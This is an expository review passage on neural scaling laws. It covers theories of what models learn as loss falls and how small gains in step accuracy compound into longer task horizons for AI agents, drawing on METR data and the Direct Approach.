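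Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, puts more weight on efficiency. Lu treats the computing power in a scaling law as an abstract amount of work, and the resources needed to do that work depend on how efficient real machines are. As returns diminish, each further reduction in loss takes more resources, but gains in efficiency can offset the increase. Under both accounts, progress can stay steady from year to year even as each added unit of computing power brings a smaller improvement.

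The main reply to Ord is that loss, or its reciprocal, is the wrong measure of a model's value, because a small reduction in loss might be very valuable if it makes the model reliable enough to do a job. Ord largely accepts this. He writes that "the real-world impacts may scale much better" than the technical measures, and that financial returns could even grow faster than costs. His argument therefore shows how many resources it takes to reduce loss, but doesn't settle how much the reduction is worth.

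In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), the commenter Ben West pointed to charts from OpenAI in which computing power and revenue both roughly tripled each year, which might suggest that value was keeping pace with cost. West noted that if a task twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, doubling task length doesn't pay off when it more than doubles the cost. He found it implausible that value is exactly proportional to length, and asked whether anyone had evidence on how a model's value changes with its capabilities.

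Ord doubted that the extra computing power had caused the extra revenue. That would require revenue to rise almost exactly in proportion to computing power, even though loss falls so slowly as computing power increases and revenue also depends on competitors, prices and the supply of new customers. He thought it more likely that growing revenue had determined how much computing power OpenAI could afford. In that case, the charts don't show how much a lower loss is worth.

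## Mathematical models of what is learned as loss falls

Scaling laws estimate how much model size, data or compute a reduction in loss requires, but they don't describe what the model learns in the process. Several mathematical theories try to explain this. Each starts from an assumption about text or data in general, and most derive a curve on which excess loss falls as a power of model size or training data, as it does in the Chinchilla formula. Because such different assumptions lead to the same kind of curve, the curve alone can't show which of them is right. The theories differ on whether a late reduction in loss comes from learning rarer skills, larger combinations of skills or rarer facts, from approximating the target function more finely, or from using more distant text.

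### Skills in order of use

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact, carry out an algorithm such as addition, or provide some other basic skill, and a network either has it or lacks it. They assume that networks learn the most useful skills first, and that the frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law. If k numbers the skills in order of use, the share of tokens that skill k helps to predict is

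pₖ ∝ k^(−(α+1))

Suppose that each token depends on at most one skill, and that the loss on such tokens averages b before the network learns the skill and a afterwards. A network with the first n skills then has the loss

L(n) = a + (b − a)(pₙ₊₁ + pₙ₊₂ + …) ≈ a + constant × n^(−α)

The loss has a floor of a. The excess above that floor is b − a times the share of text that requires skills the network hasn't learned. Summing the tail of the power law shows that this excess is proportional to n^(−α), where n is the number of skills learned. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size, so excess loss is also proportional to model size raised to the power −α.

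The formula can also be used to calculate how many more skills a network must learn for a given fall in loss. With α = 0.34, the exponent for model size in the first Chinchilla fit, halving the excess loss requires 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7, times as many skills. The last skill learned is then needed about one fifteenth as often in text as the last skill learned before the halving. Michaud and colleagues assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, so it also needs about fifteen times as much text. The table below starts from an arbitrary 1,000 skills and assumes that computing power is proportional to parameters times text.

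| Excess loss | Skills learned | Relative frequency of the newest skill | Share of the originally uncovered text that the added skills cover | Computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | – | 1 |
| 1/2 | 7,700 | 1/15 | 1/2 | 120 |
| 1/4 | 59,000 | 1/240 | 1/4 | 14,000 |
| 1/8 | 450,000 | 1/3,600 | 1/8 | 1,600,000 |

If capability means the number of skills, late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains. With each halving of the excess loss, each unit of loss removed brings fifteen times as many new skills as it did during the previous halving, while each unit of added computing power brings only one fifteenth as many as it did then. If each skill instead counts in proportion to its use in text, late reductions bring no disproportionate gain, because the skills gained per unit of loss removed always account for the same amount of text.

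In this model, the capability gained per unit of loss is the average value of one use of the skills the network is learning at that point. A skill one fifteenth as common as an earlier one contributes as much only if each use is worth fifteen times as much. This can happen, because a skill that is rare on the web may come up all day for someone who uses a language model to check proofs, and it may be the one missing step without which the rest of a long task is worthless. But a stored fact also counts as a quantum, so the 6,700 skills that the first halving adds could be mostly methods of reasoning or mostly isolated facts, such as footballers' dates of birth.

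Michaud and colleagues also consider a variation in which a network without the relevant skill can only guess a token from its overall frequency. Rare tokens then start with a higher loss, and a skill fifteen times rarer saves almost four bits more each time it is used. The loss curve barely changes, because the variation only adds a term in n^(−α) log n. But a late reduction in loss now comes from less text than an early reduction of the same size. If skills are weighted by how often they are used, this somewhat weakens the claim that small late reductions bring disproportionately large gains.

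### Tests on toy data and real models

To test the model, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with the structure it requires. Each input was a string of 600 bits. The first 500 bits indicated one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network had to determine whether a different set of three bits among the other 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law with α = 0.4. Small networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while their average loss fell smoothly.

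The exponents fitted less well. The model predicts that the time needed to learn a subtask grows as 1/p, where p is the subtask's frequency, but the measured time grew as about 1/p^0.81. The networks therefore learned rare subtasks sooner than expected, and loss fell with training time with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a general pattern in which the quantization model predicts the exponent for model size accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

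For real language, Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens. The models had between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that encode tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, as the theory requires, but on most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on many skills, each of which helps a little. This explanation makes the theory consistent with the results but also harder to refute, since enough small drops look the same as a smooth decline. They acknowledge that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

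They also tried to measure how often each skill is needed to predict text. Their method groups tokens by gradient, which is the direction in which training on a token would change the model's parameters. If the model uses the same mechanism to predict two tokens, training on either should change the same parameters. They applied the method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently, and many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

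When Michaud and colleagues ranked the groups by size, size fell with rank as a power law with an exponent of about −1.24. The theory predicted −1.08, because the average loss of the Pythia models fell with model size with an exponent of 0.083. They put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so they count this as rough agreement. On the artificial task, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

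This uncertainty greatly affects the number of skills. The exponent of 0.083 comes from a fit to average loss, whereas 0.34 comes from a fit to the excess above a floor. With α = 0.083, a halving would take about 4,200 times as many skills instead of 7.7 times. The measured −1.24 is within 0.2 of both −1.08 and −1.34, so it doesn't establish which exponent is right. The figure of 7.7 therefore illustrates how the model works and is not an estimate of how many skills any real system has gained.

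A power law in loss doesn't prove that how often skills are used follows a power law. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) derives a power law in loss from barriers that a network must cross before it finds a new skill. If the heights of the barriers follow an exponential distribution, the waiting times follow a power law. In this model, some skills come late because they are hard to find. Difficulty is closer than rarity to what Gwern means by "deep". *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* cites experiments in which networks trained on random walks over graphs showed power-law scaling, although the data had no explicit power law.

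### Combinations of skills

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask why training on ten times as much text changes a model's behaviour so much while reducing its loss only slightly. They argue that the model's misunderstandings are reflected in its excess loss, which roughly halves when model size and training text both grow tenfold.

Like Gwern, they illustrate this with a pronoun. In the computer scientist Terry Winograd's sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", a model that can't tell who feared violence has one bit of excess loss on that question.

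In Arora and Goyal's theory, text consists of short pieces, and understanding each piece takes k skills drawn at random from a very large set. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood a piece. The model's competence at a skill is its success rate on the pieces that require that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on the pieces that require both. They prove that when a model's excess loss halves, the competence they can guarantee for pairs of skills matches what they could guarantee for single skills before. After another halving, the guarantee for sets of four skills reaches that same level.

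To prove this, suppose the new model fails on half as many pieces as the old one, and we join the pieces at random in twos. A joined piece fails if either half fails, so the new model fails on about the same share of joined pieces as the old model did on single ones. A joined piece also requires 2k random skills, which form k random pairs. The old model's guarantee for single skills therefore applies to the new model for pairs of skills.

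The guarantee comes from random graph theory. When each piece's skills are drawn at random, a small share of failures can't cause high failure rates on many skills at once, even if the failures fall in the worst possible places, such as on all the pieces that need the same few skills. With eight skills per piece (k = 8) and failures on 10% of pieces, the theorem implies that at least 80% of skills work in about 69% or more of the pieces that need them. If failures fall to 5% of pieces, that 69% rises to about 83%, and at least 80% of skill pairs work in about 69% or more of the pieces that need both.

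Arora and Goyal give an example with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, to 10 trillion tokens, the larger model should be good at most sets of eight skills. There are about 10³² such sets, and the training text can contain only a tiny fraction of them. The model therefore can't have memorised most of them and must combine skills in ways it has never seen.

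In this result, each halving of the gap between the loss and its floor doubles the size of the combinations the model can handle. A fixed fall in loss therefore adds more to that size the closer the model is to the floor, which seems to support the last-bits claim. But the proof doesn't involve any new skill. It shows that a model with half the failure rate can handle two pieces in a row as reliably as the old model handled one, by the same arithmetic that governs success over many steps. The lower error rate alone accounts for the enormous growth in the number of combinations.

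The result depends on two strong assumptions, one of which is that a model's loss on the questions closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text, to within a factor such as 1.1. Arora and Goyal can prove only a weaker claim, that if the excess loss at some place in the text is ε, there is a rather artificial two-way question there that the model gets wrong with probability at most √(2ε). Halving ε lowers that limit by only 29%.

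The other assumption is that text mixes skills at random. In real writing, difficult skills tend to occur together. A page of algebraic geometry, for example, needs dozens of rare ones. A model could therefore keep failing on such pages while improvement on easier text lowered its average excess loss, as nostalgebraist suspected. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters of text, such as mathematics and news, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each. They also warn that many skills and combinations of skills may remain unlearned, and that their guarantee applies only to text like the training data.

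The theory implies that the same loss guarantees more competence when each piece of text requires more skills. A low loss on a college textbook should therefore indicate more competence than the same loss on a children's story.

### Finer approximation

Nostalgebraist's picture of a pancake-shaped pattern came from a theory that does not divide learning into separate skills. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, treat the data as points on a smooth d-dimensional surface, the data manifold. In their model, the network approximates the correct prediction, which varies smoothly across this surface.

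A network with N parameters in effect divides the surface into about N cells and fits a simple function within each. The width of a cell shrinks as N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many cells. If the fit within each cell is a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the error of the prediction shrinks as the square of the width. The excess loss shrinks as the square of that error, which gives

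excess loss ∝ N^(−4/d)

An exponent of 0.34 corresponds to about 12 dimensions. Halving the excess loss again takes 7.7 times as many parameters, as in the quantization model. The extra parameters in that model held 6,700 new skills for every 1,000 old ones, whereas in this one they make each cell about 16% narrower. On this account, a late reduction slightly improves everything the language model already does, without adding anything new in kind. This is how nostalgebraist thought larger models improve.

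In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the theory to the amount of training data. With D training examples, the distance from a new point to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where d is the dimension of the data. They tested the theory by having one network label random inputs and training other networks to copy the labels, which let them choose d. The scaling exponents were close to 4/d. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets.

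Bahri and colleagues also merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones. This changed the networks' performance but not the exponent. Adding noise to the images of another collection did change the exponent strongly. They infer that the networks mostly learn the structure of the inputs rather than anything specific to the task. If the same is true of language, researchers may be able to learn little about any particular ability from the shape of the loss curve.

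Smoothness is a doubtful assumption for text, since adding the word "not" hardly changes a sentence's wording but can reverse what follows. Sharma and Kaplan's approach can partly address this problem, because they measure the dimension in a network's internal representations, where two sentences that look alike may lie far apart. Bahri and colleagues mention that GPT-3 had shown new behaviour at scale, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples, but they don't derive this from their theory.

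### A longer list of facts

A learner that only memorises can produce the same kind of curve. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, imagines a learner that stores every item it sees together with the right answer. It answers correctly if it has met the item before and fails if it hasn't. If item i turns up with probability θᵢ, the expected error after n examples is

Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Each term is the probability that item i comes up now and has not come up in the n examples so far. If the probabilities follow the power law θᵢ ∝ i^(−(α+1)), the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). With α = 1, halving the error takes four times as many examples. With α = 0.1, the tail of rare items is much longer, and halving the error takes about 2,000 times as many.

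Michaud and colleagues derive the same exponent, α/(1+α), for the effect of training data in the quantization model. The formulas agree because in both theories the learner acquires separate items in order of frequency. The curve is the same whether an item is a method of reasoning or a telephone number, so a smooth power law does not rule out Gwern's worry that a model might merely be absorbing more facts.

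Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic as a Deep Learning model", though he thinks it captures a true reason for the scaling laws. Almost every long sentence is new, so a learner that never generalised could hardly predict text.

Real word frequencies cause a further problem because they follow a power law with α close to zero, for which the formula predicts no improvement at all. Hutter used the first 20,469 words of a book, in which more than half of the different words appeared only once. The measured curve still looked roughly like a power law for a while, because any real list is finite, and then fell faster. *Physics of Skill Learning* finds the same problem in the quantization model, where the exponent for model size would be zero if skills had the frequencies of words. If either theory is right, the items a language model learns must have a shorter tail of rare cases than words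 do.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's list with data generated by hidden rules. Each symbol expands into lower-level symbols, much as a sentence expands into phrases and then words. With v symbols, m ways to expand each one and L levels, the error stays high until the learner has about v × m^L examples, then drops along an S-shaped curve. Each further level multiplies the number of examples needed by m. In this model, the learner acquires deeper structure late, and the earlier loss gives little indication that it is about to do so.

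### More distant text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts the exponent from measurements of the text. It argues that more training text lets a model use words further back. Suppose the strongest correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−κ). Estimates of such correlations from P tokens contain random noise that shrinks as 1/√P. A model can learn from a correlation only once it exceeds the noise, so the model's usable context grows as P^(1/(2κ)).

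Suppose also that the entropy of the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its limit as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to make full use of everything within reach, most of its excess loss comes from what lies beyond. Substituting the usable context for n gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2κ))

The researchers measured both quantities for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then trained small models on different amounts of each. The losses fell at about the predicted rates, with no parameter fitted to the losses. The last two rows of the table follow from the measured values.

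| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ, for entropy | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| κ, for correlations | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted exponent | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Text needed to halve the excess loss | about 40 times as much | about 140 times as much |
| Usable context after halving | about 8 times as long | about 14 times as long |

This theory supports Gwern's order of learning more directly than the others do. If text becomes more predictable only slowly as context lengthens, much of the remaining excess loss comes from not using distant text, and each late reduction comes from using text further back.

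But long-range correlations are not always deep, since a repeated name can create one too. The theory also assumes that models quickly learn whatever can be predicted from nearby text. Yudkowsky's list of primes shows how this assumption can fail, because factoring 8,051 is hard even though all the information needed is right next to the answer. If such cases are rare, they contribute too little to the average loss to be visible in the curve.

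The measurements support the assumption for typical text. With up to 12 tokens of context, the loss approached its limit faster than the overall curve fell. But the usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. The researchers consider it an open question whether the theory holds for current systems, which train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

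### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

The theories differ in how they relate the exponent for training data to the one for model size. In the quantization model, the data exponent must be smaller. A size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.34/1.34, or about 0.25. In the approximation theory of Bahri and colleagues, the two should be equal. The first Chinchilla fit gave 0.28 for data, somewhat nearer to 0.25 than to 0.34, and Michaud and colleagues cited this as support for the quantization model.

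The later refit by Besiroglu and colleagues instead gives exponents of about 0.35 for model size and 0.37 for data. These are nearly equal, and the quantization model predicts a smaller exponent for data than for size. The refit covers only one family of models, and Michaud and colleagues found the results of other studies too messy to test the prediction. Nearly equal exponents would not rule out discrete skills. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, and it predicts equal exponents for model size and training steps.

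The loss on individual tokens gives a more direct test of whether learning is discrete. It should drop abruptly when the model learns a discrete skill or fact that the token needs, but decline gradually on every token if the model is refining an approximation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, report that in large training runs most of the fall in a token's loss happens within a limited interval, which favours discrete learning. But Hutter's learner also improves in sudden steps, each time it meets a new item, so this test can't distinguish learning skills from learning facts.

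Shortening the context would test whether late gains come from distant text. If they do, a model limited to 30 tokens of context should stop improving early, while one with a long context continues to improve. If late gains come mainly from rare facts or difficult local reasoning, shortening the context should reduce those gains much less.

The most informative test of whether small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains would use patterns that are missing from the training text. A developer could remove every document that combines two particular skills, train a series of models to progressively lower loss, and test each model on the missing combination. A model that only memorises would never improve on it. If Arora and Goyal are right, each time the excess loss halves, models should become about as good at most such pairs as they were at the single skills before the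 halving.

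## How small gains per step add up over long tasks

Many useful tasks require a long series of steps, and a single wrong step makes the whole attempt fail. One false inference invalidates a proof, and one misplaced variable can stop a program from running. In such tasks, a small rise in step accuracy, the probability that a model gets one step right, can greatly increase the number of steps it completes before failing. This is probably the strongest proposed mechanism by which small improvements could produce large ones, and it works whether or not the last reductions in loss reflect deeper understanding.

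Suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any failed step fails the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. The task horizon at 50% success is the value of n at which pⁿ equals one half:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Step accuracy | Horizon at 50% success, in steps | Horizon at 80% success, in steps | Success on a task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0.003% |
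| 99% | 69 | 22 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 99% |

When step accuracy p is close to one, the horizon H is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising step accuracy from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps to the horizon, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds about 350. A test of single steps would show a gain of 0.1 percentage points in both cases, but the second gain halves the remaining errors while the first removes only a tenth of them. Removing a given fraction of the remaining errors therefore multiplies the horizon by about the same factor whether the improvement comes early or late.

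### The transitional range

janus made this argument in 2021, in the comments on nostalgebraist's draft. A model that makes an acceptable choice for 90% of tokens almost never completes a task 100 tokens long. At 99% it succeeds more than a third of the time, and at 99.9% about nine times out of ten. janus thought such a change could turn a hopeless task into one that people could automate with a few extra tricks, because a surrounding system can often allow for rare errors but not for frequent ones. In experiments by janus and collaborators, larger models were dramatically better at solving mathematical problems in several steps, while their accuracy at solving a problem in a single step rose more evenly.

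The argument was new to nostalgebraist, who was puzzled that the quality of models' writing improves smoothly with size, even though writing ordinary text also takes many steps. He offered two explanations. An odd word choice seldom ruins a text at once, so oddness builds up gradually. Most text is also easy, so even a small model's chance of producing an acceptable next token is very close to one. Compounding therefore produces a striking change only when larger models raise p, the chance of success at each step, through a transitional range, as in janus's example of going from 90% to 99% and 99.9%.

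The range of step accuracy over which success climbs from 10% to 90% depends on the length of the task. It is 79% to 99% for a task of 10 steps, 97.7% to 99.9% for 100 steps, and 99.977% to 99.999% for 10,000 steps. In each case the error rate per step has to fall about 22-fold. At any given time, a model will seem to improve rapidly on tasks of one length, while it already does much shorter ones reliably and still fails at much longer ones.

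He also suspected that anyone could make performance on any task jump suddenly by forcing the model to do it in many steps. Single-step arithmetic might jump for a similar reason, if the model's layers have to carry out a sequence of operations that must all succeed. Researchers have since made a related argument about all-or-nothing scoring on benchmarks. Another comment in the thread proposed training several models to see whether such tasks depend unusually strongly on the number of layers.

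### Adding up a list

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the compounding formula to argue that heavy spending on larger models may still be worthwhile. Step accuracy only has to rise from 50% to 71%, then 84%, 92% and 96%, for the horizon to double each period. Because the gains shrink each time, progress would appear to stall on a benchmark of short questions while the horizon grew exponentially. But this sequence assumes that the error rate keeps roughly halving, which the formula can't guarantee.

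They then measured horizons on a task that requires almost no thought. A model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it gets one or more of the words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. In their worked example, "apple" stands for 5, "banana" for 0, "cherry" for 7 and "grape" for −4, so the total is 5 after the first two words and 8 after all four. The prompt supplies both the knowledge and the plan, so a failure can only come from execution, which means carrying out steps the model already knows how to do.

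The first experiment used four Qwen3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three Gemma3 models, with 4 to 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy per step had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5%, well below what the model achieved on the first step.

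Larger models sustained the task for considerably longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. The result is interesting because the task needs no extra knowledge that a larger model might store. However, it doesn't directly test whether small late reductions in loss bring disproportionately large gains, since the paper compares models of different sizes and doesn't relate their horizons to their losses.

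Separate tests traced the difficulty to keeping track of the total. Models were almost perfect at looking up values over long runs and at adding pairs of numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to add given numbers to a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

### Errors that breed errors

Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption of a constant p. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes. The model might perform worse when the context is long, or its earlier mistakes might make further mistakes more likely, an effect they call self-conditioning. To separate the two, they replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

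Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell further as the share of errors planted in the history rose, and increasing model size did not help with this, even for the largest models.

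Their explanation is a problem for anyone who hopes to lengthen the tasks models can complete by lowering loss. Pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a page full of wrong sums most likely continues with another wrong sum. A better predictor may be better at detecting that the writer is careless, and so more likely to produce another error. In 2021, janus made the similar point that GPT could not take back a mistake and treated it as fact once it was in the text.

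Models that reason before answering did not have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to get the task right rather than merely continue the text. The models also worked out each turn afresh, without their earlier reasoning in view. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect, and asking it to check its previous total gave mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but this works only on tasks that don't depend on the hidden turns.

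Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words that a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, no model managed more than six, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If steps were independent, these figures would correspond to step accuracies of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Claude-4 Sonnet. A difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would then account for a fivefold difference in length.

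These results come from one artificial task, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. The task gives no credit for correcting an error, and it lacks the many possible actions and multiple good plans found in real work. They also looked through published records of failures by AI agents, systems that use tools to work through a task on their own. By their rough count, something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third.

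The experiments support the claim that tiny gains per step can let models complete long tasks. They are much weaker evidence that lower loss produces those gains, because the largest improvement came from reasoning, which reinforcement learning strengthens without aiming to lower loss on general text.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Steps are easy to count in a list of sums and hard to count in a software project. The research organisation METR instead measures the length of a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asked whether agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

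success on a task of length t = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

T₅₀, the horizon at 50% success, is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of any task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The horizon at 80% success should be 0.32 times T₅₀, and the horizon at 99% about a seventieth of it. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, should divide the horizon by another ten.

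Ord compared this curve by eye with METR's results on 170 tasks and thought it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one free parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, T₅₀ was 59 minutes, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. A good fit would suggest that tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

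METR's own results had already suggested that the failure rate isn't constant. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant rate implies a ratio of about three. In early 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is lower. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the result that February, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". If κ is 0.7, an agent succeeds on 32% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. But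 its 99% horizon is only about 1/420 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant rate.

However, a failure rate that falls over time across many tasks need not mean that agents become less likely to fail as any one task proceeds. Ord had noted in a footnote that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on easy tasks and 30 minutes on hard ones, and a test contains equal numbers of each at every length. The agent would solve 73% of the half-hour tasks. If its overall failure rate were constant, it would then solve 8% of the four-hour tasks, but it would actually solve 36%, nearly all of them easy.

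Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of this kind, however precisely measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during each task. Repeated attempts at the same task can help show whether the rate rises. If it is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task of the same kind, so the share of one-hour tasks that the agent solves on both attempts should equal the share of two-hour tasks that it solves on a single attempt. If the rate rises during a task, the second hour is riskier than the first, and the task that the agent solves in one attempt as often as it solves a one-hour task on both attempts is shorter than two hours.

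Zhao applied this method to two overlapping releases of METR's data and found no evidence of falling failure rates in any of the main analyses. For the five strongest models in the older release, the comparison pointed to rising rates. Results from the newer release were mixed, and the evidence of rising rates disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Where rates do appear to rise, the reason may instead be that a task's difficulty for agents grows faster than the time people need to complete it. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and that long tasks vary no more in difficulty than short ones, and the data can't confirm either assumption. Zhao, the sole author, writes that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding.

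How the failure rate changes over the course of a task affects how much a gain in reliability lengthens the horizon. Attempting every task twice doubles the total risk, so Zhao's comparison also estimates how the horizon responds when the failure rate doubles or halves. On the constant-rate model, halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. Zhao's median estimates for the leading models imply that halving it would lengthen the horizon by only about 30% in the older data and 43% in the newer. These figures are too low if attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together for unrelated reasons, such as shared technical faults. Even so, the doubling in the compounding formula may well overstate what agents gain in hours of work.

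*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 attempts by agents at tasks of varying length in a more controlled setting. A constant error rate per step described the decline in success as tasks lengthened better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed nearly perfect up to some critical length and then failed. In those cases, a low error rate on short tasks does not predict the horizon. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model.

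### How long a model can pass for human

Unlike the work above, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) start from loss in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, using what they call the Direct Approach. They imagine a judge who reads a text token by token and must decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If the judge is ideal and knows exactly how probable each token is under either hypothesis, the excess loss determines how much text the judge needs to decide.

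The judge begins with even odds. After each token, the judge multiplies the odds by the ratio of the token's two probabilities, or equivalently adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running score. Some tokens favour the wrong answer. But when a person wrote the text, the score moves towards the right answer by an average amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the model's excess loss. Close to the human distribution, the score moves at about the same rate when the model wrote it. A judge who stops at a certain level of odds therefore needs roughly

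length in tokens ≈ ln(odds) / excess loss per token

A judge who stops at odds of 20 to 1 needs a total excess loss of about 3 nats, the natural logarithm of 20. A model with an excess loss of 0.25 nats per token, close to Chinchilla's on the original fit, reaches that total after about 12 tokens. Halving the excess loss doubles the length to about 24 tokens, but on the same fit it takes about a hundred times the computing power.

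Real readers need far more than twelve tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence that a human judge extracts from each token by a "slowdown" factor, which multiplies the number of tokens needed by the same amount. They had no measurement of this factor and used a range of about 10 to 290. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) roughly estimates it from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a machine. Players were right 60–70% of the time after reading perhaps 30 to 50 tokens, which suggests a factor between 5 and 14.

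With a slowdown of 10, a stopping point of 10 to 1 and an assumed training budget for GPT-4, Liu calculated that GPT-4 could pass for human for about 150 words. A scientific paper is about 27 times as long. Since each doubling of length takes about a hundred times the computing power, a model that could pass for human over a whole paper would need about two billion times as much as GPT-4. Liu put the price at 200 years of the world's economic output, and took this as a sign that the first AI with general human ability would not be a scaled-up GPT.

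Liu's price estimate depends heavily on the Chinchilla fit. With the coefficients from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, GPT-4's estimated excess loss is smaller, and doubling the length takes about 50 times the computing power instead of 100. The rest of Liu's calculation then gives a price of roughly one year of world output, which is still far too expensive but about two hundred times lower than the original estimate. Liu also assumes that algorithms stay the same, although the computing power needed to reach a given loss has been falling from year to year.

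Barnett and Besiroglu regard their estimates as an upper bound on the computing power that a task requires. They assume that if nobody can tell a machine's work from an expert's, the machine must be at least as competent as the expert. The reverse doesn't hold, because a program can play Go superbly in a style that no one would mistake for a human's. Many of the differences that let an ideal judge identify a model's writing may be equally harmless, such as a slightly unusual rate of semicolons. A model could write sound scientific papers long before its papers became indistinguishable from an expert's. Liu's calculation therefore estimates what a model needs to be indistinguishable from an expert, which may be far more than it needs to be competent.

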